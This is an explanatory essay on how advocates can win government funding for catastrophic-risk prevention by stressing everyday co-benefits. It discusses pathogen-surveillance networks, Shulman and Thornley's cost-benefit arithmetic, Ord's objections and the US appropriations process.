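# Co-benefit framing as a route to government funding for catastrophic-risk policy

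## What co-benefit framing is

Co-benefit framing is a way of asking governments to fund work against pandemics, AI disasters and other possible catastrophes by pointing to its ordinary benefits, such as fewer infections in a normal winter or faster diagnosis in hospitals. Advocates who use it leave human extinction out of the pitch. They take this approach because most voters and legislators seem to care much more about the next few years than about the far future, and some projects help with both.

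One such project is the disease-detection network proposed in *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium, 2021), which would sample sewage and rivers around the world. An ordinary PCR test looks for one known germ. The consortium wanted to add metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of genetic material from everything in the sample. Software would break those fragments into strings of roughly 30 to 40 genetic letters, count each string every time a site was sampled, and flag any whose share of the total was growing exponentially. This should reveal a new virus or an invading beetle even if nobody has sequenced it before. The consortium roughly estimated that a pilot at US ports of entry and major water basins would cost about $700 million a year, and a full American system $5–15 billion a year.

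An advocate could pitch this network to a legislature in at least three ways:

- Flu and other infections fill hospital beds every winter, and health officials often learn late what is spreading. The network would spot outbreaks in the sewage. It would also catch crop pests while they are still cheap to wipe out.
- Within ten years someone could release an engineered virus that kills billions of people, many of your constituents among them. The network would buy time to respond, and the lives it would save on average are worth more than it costs.
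- A virus built to spread silently could infect almost everyone before the first deaths, and humanity might never recover. The network lowers the chance that human history ends this century.

The pitch about winter infections is an example of co-benefit framing. A co-benefit is a gain that a project to reduce catastrophic risk would bring even if no catastrophe was ever going to happen. Sewage monitoring has already produced co-benefits. In 2013 Israel's polio monitors found the virus in wastewater from the town of Rahat, health officials began mass vaccination, and the outbreak ended without any child becoming paralysed. The consortium hoped for much more from its network: a weekly census of wild species, a large store of data for biologists, jobs, and above all earlier warning of invasive species, which by one estimate cost the United States $54 billion a year. It thought that catching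 pests early could nearly pay for the whole system, though this assumes that someone acts on the warnings in time.

The pitch about the engineered virus is a present-generation case, an argument that preventing catastrophe is worth the cost for the sake of people alive today. The economist Charles Jones gives a very pure example in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He reasons that American policymakers value an existing life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* using standard cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in monetary terms.

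The pitch about the end of human history is an extinction argument, an appeal for action because humanity could be wiped out. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so a listener can accept this argument out of self-preservation. Many of its academic defenders also appeal to longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well is a key moral priority. They see the largest loss as the enormous number of people who would never live.

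A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity; Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a collapse from which it never recovers. The two can differ a lot in likelihood. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%. Politicians use "existential" more loosely. In the foreword to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a yearly progress report, the minister Darren Jones wrote that biological risks pose "an existential threat to our way of life", and used COVID-19 to illustrate this.

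### Why people confuse the first two pitches

Co-benefit framing and the present-generation case rest on different facts, though they are easy to confuse because both appeal to people alive today and neither depends on concern for distant generations. Suppose a finance minister knew for certain that no global catastrophe would happen this century. The minister would still have a reason to pay for earlier warning of flu and crop pests. But the present-generation case would fail, because it is based entirely on lives saved from such a catastrophe, and the extinction argument would fail too.

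Ministers don't get news like that, but many may doubt the risk estimates, which in practice has much the same effect. Unlike co-benefit framing, a present-generation case needs the listener to accept a probability for something that has never happened.

The distinction goes back to at least *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015). Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, took the idea of co-benefits from climate policy, where it means benefits besides the target goal. For example, a town that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions may also improve public health. Baum suggested two ways to motivate people who don't care about the far future. One was to point out that many catastrophes could happen soon, and the other was to point to co-benefits "unrelated to catastrophes". He thought the dispute over how bad pandemics could get mostly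 didn't matter, because the same public health system responds to outbreaks of every size and is worth improving anyway.

Medium-sized outbreaks make the line harder to draw. In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures on their list would be worth funding even if they only prevented outbreaks about as bad as COVID-19. They use an estimate that COVID cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which implies a risk of roughly 1% a year. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the measures to cost.

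That is a co-benefit if the threshold for a global catastrophe is set at 5 billion deaths, because preventing another COVID is a gain even if nothing worse was ever going to happen. A health minister could fairly reply that COVID was itself the catastrophe. Like the present-generation case, the calculation multiplies a loss by a probability, but it takes that probability from the historical record rather than from a forecast of an unprecedented event. This is probably the difference that matters to a sceptical legislator.

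### Co-benefits and complaints about a technology

Critics of AI often warn that it threatens jobs. This present-day harm is a reason to regulate AI, or perhaps to tax it or pay for retraining. But preventing it is not a co-benefit of safety research, because a grant to a laboratory that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend would not restore an office worker's lost job.

A co-benefit has to come from the spending itself. For AI safety, possible co-benefits include more dependable software in hospitals and power grids. Baum's example was an AI made reliably "friendly" to humanity, which could then help with other social problems. This benefit is vaguer than earlier warning of flu, and it depends on the research succeeding.

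Safety research has a real co-benefit if it would also reduce a present-day harm. For example, research into why chatbots give dangerous medical advice produces an ordinary gain if it also makes them give less of it. A finding that voters worry more about jobs than about extinction would help people who want to regulate AI, but an advocate of safety research would learn very little from it about which ordinary gains could win a grant.

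### Words, test and design

An advocate who uses co-benefit framing can change the pitch's wording, the test a project must pass, or the project's design. These changes carry quite different dangers.

Wording is the easiest thing to change. *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)* (Snyder-Beattie and Alley, 2022) listed an early detection center first among its "longtermist biosecurity projects". Jeff Kaufman, then a co-leader of the Nucleic Acid Observatory, told a chemical and biological defence conference that his team worked on detecting threats "released by governments or non-state actors". A profile for an effective altruism website, *Jeff Kaufman* (2026), describes the same work as an effort to detect stealth pandemics before they spread too far. The Observatory has also changed its name to SecureBio Detection, and its parent organisation, SecureBio, told readers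 the work would stay the same.

If the framing changes only how a policy is described, the main harm is a lack of candour. A legislator who votes for flu surveillance still gets it, but may feel manipulated on learning that its advocates were chiefly afraid of extinction, and may trust the next request less. Baum expected little trouble of this kind. He thought most people would see the far-future benefit as a bonus and would appreciate advocates who had made the effort to find out what they cared about.

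Shulman and Thornley are more worried. They think the public may suspect longtermists of wanting to impose heavy burdens on living people for the sake of future ones, and may shut them out as a result. They propose that longtermists commit, in private as well as in public, to a policy based on cost-benefit analysis and on what citizens are willing to pay for. Advocates would then have to abide by the ordinary case they make. Both positions are guesses about how people would react, and neither comes with evidence from legislators.

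The measure a funder uses to rank projects can change which ones get built. A funder could rank them by their ordinary gains per dollar, by the number of living people they would save on average, or by how far they lower the risk of extinction. A refuge is a large shelter in which a small group could survive a disaster and later rebuild civilisation. It ranks well only on the extinction measure, because it does very little in a normal year and in a catastrophe would save only a tiny share of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley call projects of this kind pure longtermist goods. An advocate who picks a refuge for its effect on extinction risk can describe it in the language of public health, but a funder who ranks projects by public health gains would not choose it.

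A project can also stay on the list but have its design changed. A legislature that wants warning of ordinary outbreaks could reasonably buy a network of targeted tests, which are usually more sensitive than untargeted sequencing for known germs. The UK government has built a wastewater system roughly like this, with samples from 31 sites and targeted tests for 12 priority pathogens. It could provide much of the benefit described in the winter-infections pitch. But those 12 tests would be nearly useless against an unfamiliar virus, and the consortium pointed out that any fairly sophisticated attacker would build a weapon without the sequences that existing tests look for. Untargeted sequencing is therefore the most important part of the network for a catastrophic engineered pandemic.

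The same choice has come up in the United States. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Simon Grimm of the Nucleic Acid Observatory complained that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, could spend its current money only on targeted tests, which left metagenomic sequencing largely without funds. He asked the federal government for up to $100 million a year to change this. He promised better information on seasonal disease and hundreds of billions of dollars in avoided economic damage. He also warned that AI could help people engineer viruses, but did not mention extinction.

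Grimm's network would take nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports, wastewater from aircraft at six, and samples from patients with respiratory illness who had tested negative for known germs. Unlike the network in the 2021 proposal, it would not sample rivers, so it would lose most of the gains for forestry and conservation. The ordinary gains an advocate can honestly promise therefore depend on where the network samples. A legislature that cared mostly about tree pests would want river sampling, while one that feared a new human virus would probably start with airports.

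Sometimes a design that helps guard against catastrophe also delivers the ordinary benefit well. The UK government also pays for metagenomic sequencing at 18 National Health Service sites, for patients with severe respiratory illness. Diagnosis takes seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. The programme gives doctors a better test while equipping the country to detect germs nobody was looking for. The fit is still imperfect, because a system that samples only very sick people would be slow to detect a virus that spreads for months without symptoms.

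Baum wrote that "the far future does not care why people acted to help it". This is a good defence of co-benefit framing as long as the reason for funding a project doesn't affect the project. It fails if a country gets only the 12 targeted tests because the case for funding was based on winter flu. Baum believed that advocates could reduce a large part of the total risk, probably most of it, without mentioning the far future. He based this on a survey of examples and called for quantitative work to check it. He also accepted that some measures, such as a permanent blockade of island nations to keep disease out, might make sense only for the sake of the far future.

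The first question about co-benefit framing is whether it has brought these projects money they would not otherwise have had. This is hard to establish, because a pandemic or a security scare may have led governments to spend more anyway. The second is whether it distorts the choice of projects, steering money towards those with visible everyday benefits and away from those that would do more to prevent a catastrophe. For example, a legislature could fund disease detection generously but choose a network that is less useful against a catastrophic pandemic.

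## The cost-benefit case that counts only people alive today

An advocate who leaves extinction out of the pitch still has to explain why a government should spend hundreds of billions of dollars to prevent disasters that have never happened. Shulman and Thornley offer an explanation that a treasury official could check. They count only American deaths, value them as the US Department of Transportation values road deaths, and conclude that the country should spend far more on prevention than it does. Richard Posner, an American judge, had applied cost-benefit analysis to disasters on this scale in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, and Baum had argued in 2015 that the case for action doesn't depend on the far future. Shulman and Thornley estimated the costs of a list of projects and weighed them against the benefits much as a government agency would.

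### The risk and the price of reducing it

Shulman and Thornley start with the size of the risk. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An event that kills 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people kills at least five in nine, so an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley put that at roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

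They then list things the US government could buy over a decade:

- the biodefence programme in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, which included better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics ($176 billion, if Congress funded it for ten years)
- a Nucleic Acid Observatory covering the United States ($122 billion)
- a bigger staff and budget for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention ($0.8 billion)
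- measures against nuclear war, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert (up to $10 billion)
- research on AI safety and governance (up to $10 billion)

The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly all of it is for biological threats. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures but gets about 3% of the money.

Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or about a twentieth of the total. They base this number on a thought experiment rather than on studies of the projects. They ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ only in the things we are unsure about, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. The rest of their argument depends on this guess. The 17% figure does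 not enter the arithmetic again and only helps to make the guess look modest.

### Turning lives into dollars

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the sum people will pay for small cuts in risk that together save one expected life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. That would save one life on average, and together they would pay $7 million, which is their VSL. Economists sometimes estimate the VSL by asking people what they would pay. They also look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms, and at how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data.

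If the risk of global catastrophe falls by 0.1 percentage points, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At a VSL of $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, saving those lives is worth $1.27 trillion.

The expected number of lives saved is an average over very different outcomes. If the guess is exactly right, the package prevents no global catastrophe in 999 cases out of 1,000 and saves more than 180 million Americans in the remaining case. A minister who funds a new crash barrier can point to figures showing that it saves a few drivers every year, but one who funded this package purely to prevent a global catastrophe would almost certainly have no such result to show.

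The $1.27 trillion would be right if the whole benefit arrived this year. Governments discount later benefits, meaning they count them for less, because money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere and people generally prefer to have good things sooner. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a benefit ten years away is divided by 1.07 ten times, which roughly halves it. Shulman and Thornley assume the worst timing, with the government paying the full cost at the start and getting the whole benefit at the end of the decade. This reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above $400 billion.

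About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Most of the rest would go to children born during the decade, because they would have nearly their whole lives ahead of them. Counting only people alive in 2025 leaves about $517 billion in benefits, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even for a voter who gives no weight to people not yet born.

### Which discount rate the government uses now

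The official American discount rates have changed twice since 2023. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets them in Circular A-4 for regulations and Circular A-94 for spending programmes. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (Graham and Noe, 2026) traces the history for regulations. From 2003, agencies had to report results at both 3% and 7%. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced these with a single rate of 2%, although most of its peer reviewers wanted more than one rate.

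President Trump reversed this in January 2025 with an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which required the budget office to restore the 2003 rules. In April the budget director, Russell Vought, issued *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025), which restored the 1992 rules for spending programmes. Those rules, set out in *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), require a base discount rate of 7% after inflation, roughly what private investment was then earning before tax. Vought also issued *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (2026), but the annual rates it updates are based on the Treasury's borrowing costs and apply to tasks such as comparing a lease with a purchase, not to the benefits of a public programme.

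The discount rates are now 3% and 7% for regulations and 7% for spending. Shulman and Thornley used 7% as their most pessimistic rate, but a budget analyst would now start from it because their package is nearly all spending. Graham and Noe expect future administrations to keep using several rates, though not necessarily these.

The official value of a statistical life (VSL) has risen, which helps the advocates' case. The main figure in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for inflation and incomes, was $11.8 million for 2021 and is $14.2 million for 2025. The table applies different assumptions to the same $400 billion package.

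| Assumptions | Cut in risk | VSL | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| Conservative, with the VSL for 2025 | 0.1 points | $14.2 million | 7% | $1.3 trillion | $3.30 |
| Larger cut in risk | 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| Larger cut, 2021 main VSL | 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 7% | $5.5 trillion | $14 |
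| Larger cut, 2021 main VSL, lower discount rate | 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk than 0.1. They say this gives a benefit-cost ratio above 5 with their other cautious assumptions, and above 20 with the main VSL and a 3% discount rate. Most of the increase in the ratio comes from the larger cut in risk, which has the least evidence behind it. A cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter of the decade's combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war, which seems like a lot to expect from a package that spends at most $10 billion on AI.

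Health economists often use a stricter test, the cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), or year of life in full health. At $100,000 per QALY, the conservative version of the package is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, the benefit would halve and the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth. Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold badly out of date, and believe many of the individual projects would pass it anyway.

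### Where the co-benefits come in

None of these figures includes a co-benefit. Shulman and Thornley count only the value of avoiding events that kill at least 5 billion people. They leave out the value of better hospital tests and of controlling ordinary flu, crop pests and any pandemic that kills a few hundred million people. They also leave out foreigners' lives and the possibility that people would pay more to avoid a death from plague or famine than one in a car crash. Adding any of these would improve the ratio.

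Their separate calculation about COVID-19 does rest on a co-benefit. If pandemics like COVID-19 cost the country $16 trillion each and occur once a century, preventing a fifth of them is worth $32 billion a year.

The biological part of the package costs about $30 billion a year, which leaves a thin margin. If the measures prevented only one such pandemic in ten, they would fail this test. But the $16 trillion figure may be too low, because the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers based it on an October 2020 projection of 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed toll has since passed 1.2 million. Shulman and Thornley also think the measures would plausibly prevent more than a fifth of these pandemics. The frequency is less certain than it looks, since a rate inferred from one or two events in a century could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

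This argument doesn't carry over to AI. Nobody can count how many COVID-scale AI disasters have happened per century, so advocates of AI safety research have to use the forecasts or find some other ordinary benefit.

### Why they don't argue from future generations

Longtermists often defend spending on catastrophes by appealing to future generations instead. They argue that an enormous number of people could live in the future, that their lives would probably be good, and that it is better if more good lives are lived, so it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people reject this conclusion, and they also think it would justify far too much.

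If extinction is overwhelmingly bad, then almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worth making for a tiny reduction in the risk. Shulman and Thornley call this problem overshooting. A government that accepted this argument might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of risky fields, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave and would be trained to restart civilisation. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and sport. Very cautious rules on new technology could also deprive people of cures for their diseases. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government that tried this would lose the support of most of its citizens, so the argument can't be used to decide how much such a government should spend.

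Standard discounting would rule the argument out anyway. At a 7% annual rate, a life saved a century from now counts for about 1/870 of a life saved today, and even at 2% it counts for about a seventh. Graham and Noe note that the restored rules for regulations still let agencies report results using a discount rate that declines over time, which would give distant generations somewhat more weight.

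Ord objected to the charge of overshooting when he commented on a draft of the chapter. He agreed that it would be wrong to halve people's incomes to cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, but argued that someone can value future people equally and still believe there are limits to the sacrifices a government may force on its citizens. He also doubted that any serious longtermist had proposed a policy that overshoots. In his book he suggested that the world spend more on protecting its future than on ice cream, and perhaps eventually 1% of its income.

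Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments have limits built in. He objected that a government can't use them to decide where to stop spending, because they don't specify how much risk a project must remove per billion dollars. This seems right, and providing that threshold is a real advantage of cost-benefit analysis. But the objection is narrower than the claim that longtermist arguments lead to extreme policies.

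### Why they expect to lose little by this

Shulman and Thornley think a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations first, partly because both would fund many of the same projects at today's low levels of spending. They also expect sharply diminishing returns to further spending.

They illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak would grow into an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research might halve the chance of the outbreak, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory might halve the chance that an outbreak turns into a catastrophe. Either project alone would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point, but if the observatory already exists, safer research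 removes only a quarter of a point. Each good project leaves less risk for the next one to reduce, so the expensive projects that fail a cost-benefit test would add little once the cheaper ones were in place.

This is a good reason to think the difference would be small in percentage points. It is less reassuring to someone who believes extinction would be overwhelmingly bad, because even a small remaining risk could then matter more than anything else in the budget. The example also assumes that the cheap projects work. If they do much less than their advocates hope, there will be plenty of risk left for the expensive ones to reduce.

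Refuges are the hardest to justify, because they would save so few of the people now alive that a VSL calculation gives them almost no value. Shulman and Thornley propose counting altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP), the amount citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. They take this idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2017 that people lose something when a government violates their moral commitments, and that cost-benefit analysis should include that loss.

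American officials have already considered what people would pay for benefits that have no market price. When the Justice Department wrote rules on wheelchair access, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay even a few pennies each, on average, for others to have access. For its prison rules, it estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape. In 1989 a court struck down an Interior Department method for measuring environmental damage because it ignored the value people get from knowing that pristine wilderness exists.

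If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for pure longtermist goods such as refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley think this would be enough to build extensive refuges. They want governments to spend no more on such goods than citizens are willing to pay, and longtermists to raise that amount by making their moral case to the public.

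The $5 is an illustration, and they cite no measurement of what people would actually pay. They do cite a survey in which the share of people who saw extinction as uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity, rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. But people can agree that extinction is uniquely bad without being willing to pay a tax to prevent it. OMB's rules treat willingness to pay as the basic measure of a benefit, which helps the case for AWTP. However, OMB also prefers evidence from real market behaviour, and people don't buy refuges for their distant descendants on any market, so an official would have to rely on surveys.

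### Toby Ord's objections

Ord supported making a cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes, and was sympathetic to the idea that concern for living people could justify a lot of spending, but he didn't think the numbers quite supported it.

The cost-benefit case is weaker for smaller and poorer countries. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so a given cut in global risk saves about a fifth as many of its citizens. Ord thought the British government's VSL, around £2 million, was also about a fifth of the American figure. Together, these differences would make the benefit to Britain about 1/25 of the benefit to the United States, and the package would fail a cost-benefit test by a wide margin if Britain paid for it alone.

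Thornley replied that the cautious assumptions understate the benefits everywhere, and that countries could share the cost. More generous assumptions alone don't make the benefits exceed the cost in Britain, since those that return $20 per dollar in the United States would return only about 80 cents in Britain. A purely British programme would probably be cheaper because Britain needs fewer monitoring sites, but it might also reduce the global risk less.

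Cost-sharing is a better answer, because each country would pay only part of the cost while its citizens would get the full reduction in risk. Ord replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would gain. Thornley pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to Sunstein, cost-benefit analysis suggested that the United States would gain from acting alone and would gain more if others joined. The comparison fits the United States better than Britain, which would have no reason to go first on these numbers.

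Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to test each extra dollar of spending, but Shulman and Thornley tested a $400 billion package as a whole. Ord pointed out that if the average project only just passes, many individual projects must fail, and so must the last few billion spent on some of those that pass. A government that applied the test properly would fund a smaller package.

Thornley agreed that this was important and that a fuller analysis would have to address it. He thought each project would plausibly pass under more reasonable assumptions, and he wrote a new paragraph showing the higher benefit-cost ratios. The conservative figures allow a rough check. The $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. The Nucleic Acid Observatory would need to lower it by about 1 in 5,300. The whole biological part of the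 package would need to remove about 15% of the decade's risk from engineered pandemics, assuming Ord's 3% per century is the total risk.

Those targets don't look absurd, and the one for AI looks especially easy to meet, but nobody has shown that the projects do meet them. Shulman and Thornley's point about diminishing returns strengthens Ord's objection, because a project that would pass a cost-benefit test on its own could fail once the government has paid for the others.

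Ord noted that analysts usually disapprove of large spending decisions that depend on educated guesses. He thought that even if the package were marginally worth buying, it wouldn't be a high priority for a government with limited attention. Thornley agreed that speculation was a major problem and that better estimates should be a high priority. He suggested that in the meantime advocates could point out that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

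That is true, but a sceptical official cannot check that the estimate is unbiased. Many people who publish figures on catastrophic risk chose the subject because they were already worried about it. The conservative version also has a fairly small margin for error. If the package cut the risk by 0.06 points instead of 0.1, it would no longer pay for itself.

A recent American decision suggests that officials can easily use uncertainty to set a benefit aside. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by cutting fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) summarises the agency's explanation that the old method conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted.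 The agency said it would consider other techniques and still report the reductions in pollution. Newsday quoted W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's system for valuing health risks, as saying that abandoning such estimates would "undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations".

Air pollution kills people every year, and researchers have studied those deaths for decades. If an agency can call them too uncertain to value in dollars, it could easily say the same about deaths from a disaster that has never happened. The change covers only two pollutants at one agency, though, and the Department of Transportation still publishes its value of a statistical life (VSL).

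Ord thought cost-benefit analysis has some influence on routine choices by civil servants who must apply a formal test, but little on elected politicians. Many people who would benefit from such tests find them boring, and some find them repellent. In his view, concern for future generations can be popular and motivating in a way that a benefit-cost ratio isn't.

Thornley replied that he and Shulman were proposing a criterion for what governments should fund, and that advocates could use other arguments, including longtermist ones, to get those projects funded. Ord said that if this was the claim, their views weren't far apart. The reply makes the position easier to defend, but it also means the calculation may not be much use for persuading legislators. An advocate could use it to decide that a disease-detection network is worth $10 billion a year, then argue for the network in terms of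 its benefits for winter flu.

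## How a justification becomes an appropriation

An advocate who wants $10 billion a year for a disease-detection network needs an appropriation, a grant of money by Congress. Officials and legislators can shrink or drop the request at several stages, and an argument that persuades one of them may not persuade the next. Suppose the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would run the network and wants money for the fiscal year that begins in October 2028.

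### From the agency to the President

Work on the request would begin about 18 months earlier, in the spring of 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025) describes the steps. OMB first sends agencies guidance on what to request, which can include a cap. For fiscal 2019, it told them to request no more in total than the previous year's budget had planned for them.

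The CDC's leaders then decide what to include. They can use any argument that fits the agency's mission, and some of their specialists probably worry about engineered pandemics already. But under a cap, a new network would take money from existing programmes, whose managers would defend them. Co-benefits help here if those managers can use the network's data in their own work.

The request reaches OMB in September. A budget examiner reviews it and makes a recommendation to senior officials, who mainly want to know whether it fits the President's objectives. Cost-benefit analysis probably has the most influence at this stage, because OMB writes the government's rules for it and because Ord expected it to sway civil servants more than politicians. Either pitch can succeed if it matches something the President has promised. The catastrophe argument might appeal to a President who campaigned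 on preventing the next pandemic, while one who campaigned on hospital costs might prefer the argument about winter flu.

OMB then tells the CDC how much it has approved, and the agency can appeal. After that, officials have to defend the President's figure. OMB may review their testimony and written justifications before Congress sees them, so a CDC scientist who thinks preventing extinction is the best reason to build the network might not be free to say so to a committee.

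### Committees, votes and spending plans

The President's budget, due in early February, is only a set of recommendations. Saturno and Lynch (2022) explain in *The Appropriations Process* that Congress divides its work between committees that authorise programmes and committees that fund them. An authorising committee writes the law that creates a programme. The committee can name a sum in that law, but only as an upper limit, and Congress can later appropriate less or nothing. Its members can easily accept an argument about catastrophic risk because they don't have to decide which other programme should lose money. They can put a warning about engineered pandemics and a generous figure into the same bill without giving the CDC any money to spend.

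The appropriations subcommittees have to make the trade-offs. The House and Senate each have 12, and each subcommittee writes one annual spending bill, normally under its own limit. The CDC shares a bill with medical research, schools, job training and addiction treatment. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends $209.9 billion in basic annual funding for all of these, and the network would take nearly 5% of that.

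The subcommittee's chair usually writes the first draft, after hearings at which members question agency officials about their plans. Other members of Congress can submit requests to support a programme, or to direct money to a particular local government or nonprofit. Co-benefits are most useful for these requests, because a member can ask for a sewage laboratory in their home district and later announce that it has opened. An engineered pandemic threatens every district, so it gives no member a special reason to put the network ahead of a local hospital.

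A long list of co-benefits can be less persuasive than it looks, because the benefits may fall under different subcommittees. Protecting crops is the agriculture subcommittee's responsibility, for example, and protecting soldiers is the defence subcommittee's. If the health subcommittee pays for the whole network, the full cost counts against its own spending ceiling, while some of the gains go to programmes that other subcommittees fund. One large benefit to hospitals might therefore persuade its chair more than five benefits spread across the government.

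Members have little room to change a bill once it reaches the floor. The House Rules Committee chooses which amendments they may offer, debate on each usually lasts ten minutes, and amendments must respect the spending limits. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 votes. Leaders often combine several bills, so most members would never vote on the network by itself. A frightening speech could win an amendment some votes, but it wouldn't raise the spending limits.

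Congress also usually finishes appropriations late. Since fiscal 1998 it has finished between October and May, most often in December or March, according to *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* (Aherne, 2025). Until then, a temporary measure normally funds existing programmes at about last year's rate and bars agencies from starting new ones, so an existing network can keep operating while a proposed one has to wait.

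Congress can also fund urgent and unexpected needs through a supplemental appropriation, often without the usual committee work. The money usually remains available until the agency has spent it. An argument based on catastrophic risk is probably strongest just after a disaster, when legislators can pass such a bill.

Finally, the agency decides how to spend what it gets. Congress often provides a lump sum for several related activities, and the committees explain what they want in reports, which agencies tend to follow even though they aren't binding. The Senate committee asks for a spending plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law. If the law and the reports mention only disease surveillance, the CDC might buy only targeted tests, so an advocate should try to get untargeted sequencing named in the text.

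Britain leaves much more of this to the Treasury. Departments negotiate budgets with it, usually for several years at a time. It expects them to appraise large projects using its Green Book, a manual for comparing costs with benefits to society, including lives saved. Only ministers can propose extra spending, and Parliament almost never changes the government's plans. A British advocate would gain more from a sound benefit-cost ratio and less from a laboratory in one MP's constituency.

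### Why prevention gets too little money

Preventing a catastrophe is a collective-action problem. Everyone would benefit, including people who did nothing to help, so few people have much reason to campaign for it. A company that sells sequencing machines or a state health department that would receive a grant has a much stronger reason to lobby.

Politicians also face elections long before most prevention could produce visible benefits. Shulman and Thornley cautiously give their package a 1 in 1,000 chance of success over the decade. If that chance is spread evenly, it is about 1 in 5,000 during a two-year House term. Voters might never know even if the package did prevent a catastrophe.

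Floods and storms happen often enough to study how voters treat prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with election results in more than 3,000 American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the President's party did better in a county when it had received more money in the three years before the vote, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

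Voters rewarded the President's party for disaster relief. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

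Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness. Spending 1% more on it over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49 million, or roughly $7 per dollar spent. Levees and similar projects keep working for years, so the total saving is about $15 per dollar, assuming a 4% interest rate and that projects lose 6% of their value each year.

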